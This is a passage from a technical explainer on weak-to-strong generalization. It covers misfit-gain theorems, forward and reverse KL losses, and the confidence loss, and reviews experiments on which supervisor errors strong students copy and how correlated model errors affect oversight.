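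The rule also has little practical use as it stands, because it needs the supervisor's true error. Calculating that error requires true labels, and anyone who has them can score the students directly. Simply choosing the student of the widest supervisor would have led to the same student on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78.

Charikar and colleagues found a similar relation between gain and misfit when language models scored school essays and French reviews of public services. The relation also held in synthetic tests where they applied a nonlinear function to the student's output, which makes the set of functions the student can learn non-convex. Convexity may therefore matter less in practice than realizability.

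### Extending the theorem to classification

For yes-or-no judgements, models usually minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give the answer "yes" probabilities p and q,

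KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and swapping them usually changes its value. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use the fact that it obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. With convexity and realizability as before, this gives

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − average KL(student‖supervisor)

The guarantee requires training to minimize KL(student‖supervisor), the *reverse* KL. Ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(supervisor‖student), the *forward* KL.

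Convexity is also harder to satisfy in classification than in regression, because a linear probe for classification passes its weighted sum through a curve that keeps the output between 0 and 1. Suppose one probe outputs 0.5 for every input, while another rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as some feature increases. Their average rises from about 0.25 to about 0.75 and levels off there, which no single probe can do. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a mixture of k probes and average their probabilities. The guarantee then holds up to an extra error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and grows with the number of classes.

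The theorem still assumes realizability, which never holds exactly for questions with definite answers because these probes can't output a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It also applies to cross-entropy and guarantees nothing about accuracy. A student that disagrees with its supervisor on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions could be anywhere from 10 percentage points more accurate to 10 points less.

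### How well misfit predicts the gain in classification

Mulgund and Pabbaraju used mixtures of 100 probes on frozen models. GPT-2 supervised three larger models from its family on four language datasets, and AlexNet supervised two better vision models on two image datasets. On the language tasks, every student had a lower loss than its supervisor. On both language and image tasks, students with a larger misfit had a lower loss and usually a higher accuracy. The best student on ImageNet exceeded the 64.2 percent accuracy that a probe on the same DINO model reached with ordinary training in 2023.

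The relation between gain and misfit had the right direction in the experiments, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Under the theorem, the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error due to using a limited number of probes. The bound probably failed because realizability did not hold, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss.

To test this explanation, Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student can express by definition. The gain then followed the misfit more closely, which supports their explanation. But this gain measures how far the student moves towards the best strong model, including that model's errors, rather than towards the true answers. Anyone who estimated the real improvement from disagreement alone would have overestimated it.

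The tests also leave out human preferences. Mulgund and Pabbaraju excluded the preference dataset HH-RLHF because earlier results on it were extremely noisy.

### Forward and reverse KL

Forward and reverse KL lead to different students only when the student can't match every weak label. Suppose the supervisor gives two replies probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4 of being harmless, but the student can't tell them apart and has to give both the same probability. Forward KL is lowest at the average of the two labels, about 0.70. Reverse KL is lowest at the average of their log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. Reverse KL gives more weight to the label the supervisor is more confident in.

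Reverse KL helps if the supervisor's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but a confident mistake does more damage under it. If three indistinguishable replies are all harmless and the supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 of being harmless, forward KL leads the student to 0.54 for each reply. Reverse KL leads it to 0.35, because the one bad label is enough to pull the probability below 0.5.

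A guarantee similar to Mulgund and Pabbaraju's holds for forward KL, and it needs only a single probe because the probe's log-odds are a weighted sum. But it bounds KL(student‖truth) instead of the cross-entropy. That divergence is infinite when the true answer is a definite yes or no and the student is less than certain, so the guarantee gives no useful bound for most tasks.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the guarantee for reverse KL and compare the losses by training GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with six supervisor-student pairs on each dataset. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons. Reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus a penalty for uncertain predictions, did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in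 10 of 12.

Students trained with the reverse losses still performed worse than their supervisors in two of the 12 settings. The researchers suggest that the theorem's assumptions may fail for complex models with limited training data. They also warn that reverse KL could amplify severe errors in the weak labels.

The advantage of reverse losses is less clear in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025). Xu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2 and Qwen models, again with six pairs per dataset. Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six pairs on HH-RLHF but in only one of six on CAI-Harmless.

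Their explanation is that reverse cross-entropy is insensitive to the supervisor's confidence. If every weak label moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, the best predictions under this loss stay the same, whereas the training signal from ordinary cross-entropy becomes very weak. Supervisors are probably less confident on HH-RLHF, where the students' accuracy was only about 66 to 71 percent, than on CAI-Harmless, where it was 93 to 97 percent.

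Xu and colleagues therefore also tried two losses that combine both kinds. One applies reverse cross-entropy only to the labels about which the supervisor is least confident. On every pair, one of the two combined losses had the best accuracy or tied for it. On HH-RLHF, the better one improved on ordinary cross-entropy by a modest 0.3 to 3.2 points.

### Students that could copy everything

The misfit theorems suit linear probes on frozen models, but the standard experiment fine-tunes the whole student. A large network can probably express both the truth and the supervisor's mistakes, so with unlimited weak labels both misfit and gain could fall to zero. Fine-tuned students do improve on their supervisors, so something the theorems don't describe must be stopping them from copying everything. It could be limited data, limited training, or a tendency to learn some functions before others.

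A different bound needs neither convexity nor realizability. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for some constant C,

weak error − C√misfit ≤ student error ≤ weak error + C√misfit

with all three quantities measured as KL divergences. This doesn't guarantee any improvement. It shows that the student's possible advantage shrinks as the misfit does, and reducing the misfit is exactly what training on weak labels aims at.

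The researchers also trained GPT-2 and Pythia students on CAI-Harmless for more epochs, and the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL fell below its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95 percent. Perfect imitation would have given the two models the same accuracy, so the extra training must have done further harm, perhaps by fitting the student to quirks of individual weak labels.

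Having few weak labels can restrict a student much as missing features do. The linear student that Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze can express everything its teacher can, and it trains until it fits every label. But when the number of labels, m, is small, many rules fit them all, and training produces the one with the smallest weights. That rule uses only the m directions in which the training inputs lie.

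In the example with accuracy and politeness, suppose a student able to use both features sees a single reply with above-average accuracy and average politeness. It learns the rule (0.8, 0) and has an error of 0.04, just like the student that can't represent politeness. More varied replies would also teach it the supervisor's mistake. In general, a small sample helps when its directions contain more of the truth than of the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which too many teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

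### Averaging over possible supervisors

Xu and colleagues offer a version of the misfit theorem that could apply to fully fine-tuned students. They treat the supervisor as one of many that could have resulted from different training data, and average over all of them:

expected student error ≤ expected weak error − expected misfit + residual

This requires neither convexity nor realizability, but the residual can be large enough to cancel the gain. The residual disappears if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary between supervisors but keeps any they all share, so in this ideal case the student corrects only random errors.

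To show that the residual can vanish, Xu and colleagues analyze a very wide student trained on n weak labels from a linear supervisor, with d input features and n less than d. As the models grow, the gain approaches B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of the supervisor's random weights. Oddly, the gain is largest when there are fewest labels, because the supervisor's average weights become negligible beside its random ones as d grows, which makes its labels almost pure noise. A student that ignored them and always predicted zero would gain the most. The example proves that the ideal case is possible, but it provides little evidence about supervisors that are right most of the time.

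In their language experiments, averaging the labels of several supervisors consistently lowered the student's loss, as expected if some of the supervisors' mistakes are random. But most of the students' remaining loss came from bias, the part of the error that stays the same across training runs, and larger students did better mainly because they had less bias. The cancelling of random errors is therefore probably not the main reason larger students do better.

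## Which supervisor errors a strong student copies

If a student gains by not copying its supervisor's mistakes, two equally accurate supervisors could produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing which weak labels were wrong while keeping their accuracy fixed.

### Reproducible errors and random ones

The simplest experiment trained linear probes on representations of SciQ questions and answers from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Each weak supervisor was a probe that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in each representation. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 58 to 85 percent. The student was a probe on the whole representation, so it could copy any supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples with true labels, then gave yes-or-no labels to another 13,000 to train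 the student.

The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with a supervisor on test questions far more often than that supervisor was right, so they had learned many of its mistakes.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. Suppose that 100 questions look almost identical to the student and all have the true label "correct". If 30 percent of the labels are flipped at random, about 70 of the 100 are still right, and the chance that half or more are wrong is below one in 10,000. A supervisor whose errors follow some feature of the question might mislabel all 100, and the student would have no sign that the labels were wrong.

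A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers started with the supervisor that used 300 numbers, which was about 80 percent accurate, and randomly flipped up to 10 percent of its labels. Flipping 10 percent lowered the labels' accuracy to about 74 percent. The student recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, but this gain of about six points over the noisy labels came only from removing the random noise, and the student kept the supervisor's rule.

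Li and Cai give a theoretical counterpart for squared error. In two situations, the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

However, random errors are not always better than other kinds, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues found with labels that a model had generated itself. A model would probably make the mistakes in its own labels anyway, so copying them does little harm.

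### Six sets of mistakes with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real datasets with six sets of equally accurate labels. One set came from an ordinary weak supervisor. For the other five, the researchers took the true labels and flipped as many as the supervisor had got wrong, choosing

- random examples;
- the longest prompts;
- the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident;
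- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct.

PGR varied widely between the sets. The researchers also tracked how often the student repeated the supervisor's right and wrong answers during training. With labels from a real weak model, the student often generalized well at first and later learned the mistakes. It learned them much faster when they were on the longest prompts. When the errors came from randomly flipped labels, the student often kept improving throughout training and did not learn them.

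The length test reverses the true labels on long prompts, so a student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one. This differs from an ordinary bias towards long answers, which would lead a judge to accept every long answer, including the correct ones. A fine-tuned model can apparently learn even this strange reversal easily if an obvious feature marks where it applies.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

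Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor's mistakes as easy to copy as possible by ending every prompt with the weak label, phrased as an opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?"

| Training method | Average PGR, ordinary prompts | Average PGR, weak label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

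The confidence loss, explained below, still produced a worthwhile gain on several tasks, but plain fine-tuning recovered essentially nothing.

This is a serious problem for any version of the salience account that considers only the intended concept. The pretrained model contained as much information about the tasks as before, and the weak labels were no less accurate. The only change was that the supervisor's rule had become trivial to learn. In EleutherAI's Bayesian analogy, specifying the rule had taken perhaps thousands of bits and now took only a few, so its perfect fit to the labels outweighed the student's prior for the truth.

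A student that could predict the supervisor's answer from the question alone would be in much the same position as one that sees the answer in its prompt. No real supervisor puts its answers in the prompt, but Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say.

### How many mistakes the student repeats

*Student-supervisor agreement* is the share of test examples on which the two models give the same answer. On yes-or-no tasks, it depends on the supervisor's accuracy *w*, the share *a* of the supervisor's correct answers that the student repeats, and the share *b* of its mistakes that the student repeats.

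agreement = w × a + (1 − w) × b

student accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

Suppose the supervisor is 70 percent accurate and the student repeats 95 percent of its correct answers. If the student also repeats 60 percent of the supervisor's mistakes, the two agree on 84.5 percent of answers and the student's accuracy is 78.5 percent. If it repeats only 30 percent of the mistakes, agreement falls to 75.5 percent and the student's accuracy rises to 87.5 percent. Agreement is higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the mistakes.

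Burns and colleagues found that, with plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. A student that repeated every correct answer and no mistakes would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so these students were copying errors.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, especially on examples the supervisor got wrong, so they copied fewer errors. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the weak labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. A simpler explanation is that larger models know more of the right answers. Both explanations could be true, and agreement figures alone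 can't distinguish between them.

Agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling, where PGR did not rise. In chess, a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose a different bad one. Reward modelling has only two answers, so a student that rejects the supervisor's wrong answer chooses the right one. But a larger student also has a higher ceiling, so correcting more mistakes may not raise its PGR.

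### Overfitting before the end of one epoch

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first *epoch* (one pass through the training data). With small gaps, accuracy typically rose throughout training. The decline began before the students had seen any example twice, so they must have been learning the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes rather than memorizing repeated examples, which is the usual form of overfitting.

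To estimate how much performance the student had lost by the end of training, Burns and colleagues checked it against true labels along the way and took its best result. On the language tasks, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. It was about 10 points higher than when they stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, so stopping this way, which needs no true labels, avoided only about a third of the drop. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

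Making all the labels harder to fit did not help. The group tried several standard regularization methods, including stronger penalties on large weights, without significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students copy those labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate in the end. A useful method has to make the student learn the mistakes less well than the correct labels.

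*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that strong models overfit to wrong labels on mathematics problems too. It also reports that simply filtering out those labels can leave a poorer set of questions and a student that does badly on hard ones.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had more success when they gave weight to the student's own answers. Their *confidence loss* is

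loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's verdict)

where CE is the cross-entropy. The verdict is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of each batch gets a verdict of 1, which builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced. The weight α rises from 0 during the first fifth of training and then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students.

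The loss is equivalent to training on a single blended label:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × verdict

If the weak label is 0.3, the student's verdict is 1 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.825. With α at 0.5, even a weak label of 0 would give a target of 0.5. After the first fifth of training, no weak label alone can put the target on the other side of 0.5 from the student's verdict, so verdicts formed early, when students tend to generalize well, become hard to overturn.

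This may explain why the confidence loss reduces overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Students trained with the confidence loss also agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

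With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. On some datasets it had little effect or hurt performance, for example where larger models did worse even with true labels. The loss reinforces the student's confident mistakes as readily as its correct answers, so it should help only when the student's early predictions are better than the weak labels.

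EleutherAI found weaker evidence that the confidence loss helps, using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. The higher p-value suggests that the gains were small or uneven, or that the losses on the other five datasets were relatively large. EleutherAI estimates that a model pair of this size falls in the range where the 2023 experiments showed little effect, so the two results don't conflict.

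### Estimating where the supervisor is wrong

The confidence loss gives the same weight to every weak label. One of the methods that the AI agents developed in the study by Wen and colleagues instead estimates how reliable each label is:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two chat replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies.
2. Estimate the supervisor's error rate for each kind of example, based on its confidence, the strong model's preference, how stable that preference is across prompts and whether the two models agree.
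3. Combine the weak label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, then repeat the estimate with the student's predictions. Do this twice.

For example, suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time on such examples, the corrected label still gives A a 61 percent chance. If the supervisor is right 90 percent of the time, that chance drops to 21 percent.

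This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, though they tried only one simple way to elicit them. The method needs a strong model that can already make useful judgments about the task, so it depends on salience as well as error structure.

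### Similarity before training

Agreement after training shows what a student copied. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* asks whether the similarity between the two models *before* training predicts the gain. Its measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are both right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

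Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same average probability of a correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are right 80 and 90 percent of the time agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of questions. If two models with those accuracies agree on 87 percent, CAPA is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.5. A high value means that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

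Across the paper's training runs, CAPA and the gain from weak training had a correlation of −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors less like them. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which was still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

Part of the larger figure may arise because the paper measures the gain as an improvement over the strong model's accuracy before training. A model that starts near chance accuracy on a task will not closely resemble any supervisor and will have a lot of room to improve. The researchers note that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

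The paper also measures copying more directly. On test examples that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model, trained on true labels, got right, students trained with a confidence-weighted loss were correct 71.9 percent of the time, so they repeated about 28 percent of the supervisor's mistakes. On examples where only the supervisor was right, the students were correct 42.2 percent of the time, so they had picked up some correct answers from the supervisor that the ceiling model missed.

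### Do models increasingly share mistakes?

If it helps for the supervisor and student to make different mistakes, a trend towards similar mistakes could make weak supervision less effective. *Great Models Think Alike* sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models, meaning that their mistakes were more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

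Two studies from 2026 also find substantial overlap in models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the errors of nine language models used as judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. With that much overlap, nine votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 15 frontier models, and all 15 were wrong together on about 3 percent of questions. Depending on the benchmark, that was 6 or 30 times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations.

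However, these comparisons are mostly between models of similar ability, while weak-to-strong training pairs models of different ability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared both kinds of pair on RewardBench, which tests judgements about which reply is better. The errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. The convergence among strong models therefore doesn't imply that they have come to share weak models' mistakes. It might matter more for a chain of intermediate-sized models, in which each supervisor is close in ability to its student.

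A low correlation before training does not guarantee that the student will resist the weak labels during training. Burns and colleagues put weak labels in the prompt, which did not make the student's and supervisor's knowledge more alike, but the students still copied the mistakes.

### Larger students in 2025 and 2026

The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes comes from GPT-4-family models of 2023. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) provide the best recent comparison across student sizes. They trained OLMo2 and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions labelled by the smallest model in each family. These supervisors were not fine-tuned on true labels, and their accuracy averaged 43.1 percent for OLMo2 and 52.6 percent for Qwen3.

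These accuracies set an upper limit on copying, because every mistake a student copies is also one of its own mistakes. If a supervisor is wrong on 47.4 percent of questions and the student on 14.0 percent, the student can copy at most 14.0 / 47.4, or about 30 percent, of the supervisor's mistakes. The last column gives this limit for each student.

| Student | Before training | Trained on weak labels | Trained on true labels | Most mistakes it can have copied |
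|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 90% |
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 54% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 44% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 30% |

In both families, the limit falls steadily as student size increases. This is consistent with the 2023 finding but doesn't confirm it, because the smaller students may have copied far fewer mistakes than the limit, and the larger ones were more accurate before they saw any weak labels.

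Larger students are evidently not always better at ignoring bad labels. In the OLMo2 family, the accuracy lost by training on weak labels instead of true ones grew with student size, from 0.6 to 4.5 to 6.5 points, while PGR fell from 0.91 to 0.83. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest student lost 2.7 points and had a PGR of 0.71, while the largest lost 1.0 point and had a PGR of 0.97.

Wrong labels probably caused much of the loss for OLMo2 13B. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true labels from a different dataset to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's activations, whether each of the supervisor's answers was correct. When they kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct, the 13B student reached 80.9 percent, almost the same as with true labels. The selection may also have favoured easier questions, so cleaner labels may not account for the whole improvement.

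Pretraining may be another exception. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students learned to predict text partly from the outputs of smaller models. This improved their accuracy on later tasks, but larger students had more trouble predicting text like their training data, and an 8-billion-parameter student got worse at it with every smaller teacher. These students are still learning language, so they have much less knowledge of their own to counter a teacher's errors than a pretrained model does.

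## Which errors can be corrected, given the features of the two models

Whether a student can copy a supervisor's mistake depends on the student's features. A *feature* here is a number in a model's representation, or a weighted sum of such numbers. The misfit theorem takes the student's features into account but treats the supervisor as an arbitrary function. Several other theories use the features of both models. Most of them assume that training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and predict which of the supervisor's mistakes the student will repeat.

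### Bias and variance

A supervisor's *bias* is the error that remains no matter how many true labels it trains on, because its features can't express the task. Its *variance* is the error from training on a limited sample of noisy labels.

Suppose the true score of a chatbot reply is its accuracy plus half its politeness, with both features standardized and uncorrelated. A supervisor that can use only accuracy will score replies by accuracy alone, even after training on unlimited true labels. Its average squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, and every such supervisor will underrate the same polite replies.

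A supervisor that can use both features has no bias. But if it learns from 20 labels with a noise variance of 1, and the features are normally distributed, its expected error is 2/(20 − 2 − 1), or about 0.12. A different set of 20 labels would lead to different mistakes, and 200 labels would reduce the expected error to about 0.01.

### Mistakes that the student's features can express

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deal mainly with bias. They compare the student with its strong ceiling. If y is the list of true labels for the student's n training inputs, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is approximately

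prediction gap ≈ |P_s(I − P_w)y|² / n

The matrix P_w keeps the part of a list of labels that the supervisor's features can reproduce, so (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor gets wrong. P_s keeps the part of those mistakes that the student's features can reproduce, and the student copies only that part. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap is the student's error.

In the paper's smallest example, the labels y have a variance of 1 and the strong model has a feature equal to y. The weak model has only a noisy version, √0.6 × y + √0.4 × ζ, where ζ is unrelated to y. The weak supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. This underestimates the signal by 0.4y, which adds 0.16 to the squared error, and includes the noise term 0.49ζ, which adds 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The strong student has no useful feature related to ζ, so it doesn't learn the noise term. It does learn the full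 underestimate, because 0.4y is a multiple of its own feature, so its error is 0.16.

As in the misfit theorem, the student gains nothing if its features include all of the supervisor's. This fits the poor results of Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiment, where the supervisors used part of the student's own representation.

Both models in the example also have a huge number of pure noise features. The student can use these to fit the weak labels on its training inputs almost perfectly, including ζ. The noise features of a new input are unrelated to those of the training inputs, so the memorized mistakes don't affect new predictions. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. Wu and Sahai had already proved that it can produce weak-to-strong generalization for one specific kind of data, and Xue and colleagues give a more general condition.

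A student can therefore fit the weak labels closely without learning the supervisor's mistakes. In the example, the misfit is almost zero on the training inputs but 0.24 on new inputs, which is exactly equal to the gain.

### A measure that needs no labels

The formula for the prediction gap contains the true labels. To do without them, Xue and colleagues consider the worst possible list of labels. Their measure is the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the two matrices can stretch any list. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value promises a student close to its ceiling. The calculation has five steps:

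1. Run both pretrained models on the unlabelled inputs and record their representations.
2. In each representation, keep only the directions whose variance is at least a fraction α of the largest.
3. For each model, build the matrix K of dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs.
4. For each model, calculate P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹.
5. Multiply P_s by I − P_w and find the norm of the result.

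The constant β stands for everything in training that keeps a model from fitting faint patterns. P keeps a share λ/(λ + β) of a pattern of strength λ. With β at 0.1, P keeps 91 percent of a pattern of strength 1 but only 9 percent of one of strength 0.01.

A worst-case measure can be too pessimistic. In the example with y and ζ, the norm is about 0.63. Its square gives an upper limit of 0.40 on the student's error, which is no lower than the supervisor's error. A variant, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives the correct value of 0.16. In practice, the two measures tracked students' errors about equally well.

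The researchers tested the measure in three settings, each with a fixed student and many supervisors.

| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear layer |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 similar models | Linear layer |
| SciQ, Amazon Polarity and Cosmos QA | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

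On all eight datasets, supervisors with a lower value of the measure tended to produce students with fewer errors. The most informative figures come from the two moral judgement datasets, where the researchers chose α and β using half of the supervisors and tested the measure on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the rank correlation between the measure and the student's error averaged 0.89 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.20. Each test had only 11 supervisors, so a single split could give a much weaker result.

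For the fully fine-tuned models, the researchers tried 98 combinations of α and β on each dataset and reported the best, which makes the measure look more accurate. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6. The measure also predicted the student's error better than model size did. Among the smaller language models, the supervisor's size was only weakly related to the student's error, while the measure still tracked it closely.

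These tests show that the measure can help choose a supervisor for a given student and dataset, but not that it predicts the *gain*, since a supervisor with better features also makes fewer mistakes itself. Comparing the measure with the supervisor's own accuracy would show how much it adds, but the researchers compared it only with size and dimension.

The measure also cannot explain why weak-to-strong generalization works better on one task than on another with the same inputs. It does not depend on the labels, so its value would be the same for judging whether replies are polite and judging whether they are true, even if the supervisor were good at one and very bad at the other.

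### Mistakes that come from too few true labels

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study the opposite case, in which both models can express the task almost perfectly. Nearly all of the supervisor's error is then variance. The supervisor's features span d_w directions, the student's span d_s, and the two sets share d_sw. (If directions partly align, the overlap counts the squared cosines of the angles between them.) The supervisor trains on n true labels with noise variance σ², and the student trains on N weak labels. With normally distributed features and no regularization,

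supervisor variance = σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student variance = σ² × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)] / (n − d_w − 1)

Noise in the true labels gives the supervisor an expected error of σ²/(n − d_w − 1) in each of its feature directions. The student copies the errors in the directions it shares with the supervisor, however many weak labels it gets. Errors in the supervisor's other directions are unrelated to the student's features, so they act like random label noise. Only a fraction d_s/N of that noise remains after the student fits its d_s weights to N weak labels.

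The paper illustrates this with car brands. A supervisor might recognize a brand by the car's overall design and a student by the logo. If the supervisor has learned something false about the design, its mistakes will fall roughly at random across the logos, and the student will average them out.

In a numerical example with d_w = 200, d_s = 100, n = 401 and σ² = 1, the supervisor's variance is exactly 1. The ceiling here is the strong model trained on true labels for all the data, and PGR uses errors instead of accuracies.

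| Shared directions | Weak labels | Student variance | Ceiling variance | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.505 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 0.456 | 0.010 | 0.55 |

With 90 shared directions, ten times as many weak labels hardly help. The developers would do better to train the strong model directly on the 401 true labels, which gives a variance of 100/300, or 0.33. With 10 shared directions, the weak labels are the better choice.

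In this theory, the "strong" model is the one that needs fewer directions to do the task, not the one that can express more. Pretrained language models provide some support for this definition. On a sentiment task, Dong and colleagues found that Electra needed about 700 trainable directions to keep 90 percent of its accuracy, while BERT-Tiny, with a twenty-fifth as many parameters, needed 7,000.

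### Is it good for the two models to share features?

The two theories seem to have opposite implications. Xue and colleagues' measure is lowest when the supervisor's features cover all of the student's, but Dong and colleagues' variance is lowest when the models share as little as possible. The theories differ because they concern different kinds of error. A supervisor's bias does damage where the student could have learned something about the task that the supervisor can't express, while its variance does damage in whatever directions the two models share. The ideal pair would therefore share only the directions needed for the task. Neither a count of shared directions nor a measure that ignores the labels can identify such a pair.

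Dong and colleagues confirm the variance formula in a simulation, but the setting is strange. When the overlap is 10, the supervisor lacks the 90 directions in which the target varies most, and its bias is small only because the target hardly varies at all. Calculated from the stated settings, the target's variance is about 0.0003, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. At that noise level, the best student in the table above would have an error of about 0.0006, so predicting zero for every input would give a lower error.

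The tests on real data have a different problem. To compare representations of different lengths, Dong and colleagues matched them with a random rotation, which erases any real correspondence between the two models' directions. The overlap then depends only on the numbers of dimensions. For estimating people's ages from photographs, the student used 443 directions out of 768 and one supervisor, ResNet50, used 522. The overlap expected by chance is 522 × 443/768 = 301.1, and the paper reports 301.06. In the sentiment experiment, the researchers compared directions in the parameter spaces of different models, whose parameters don't correspond, and the overlaps were again roughly what chance would give.

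These experiments therefore can't show that real overlap reduces the gain. *Great Models Think Alike* compares the models' actual mistakes, so its correlations are better evidence that dissimilar pairs do well.

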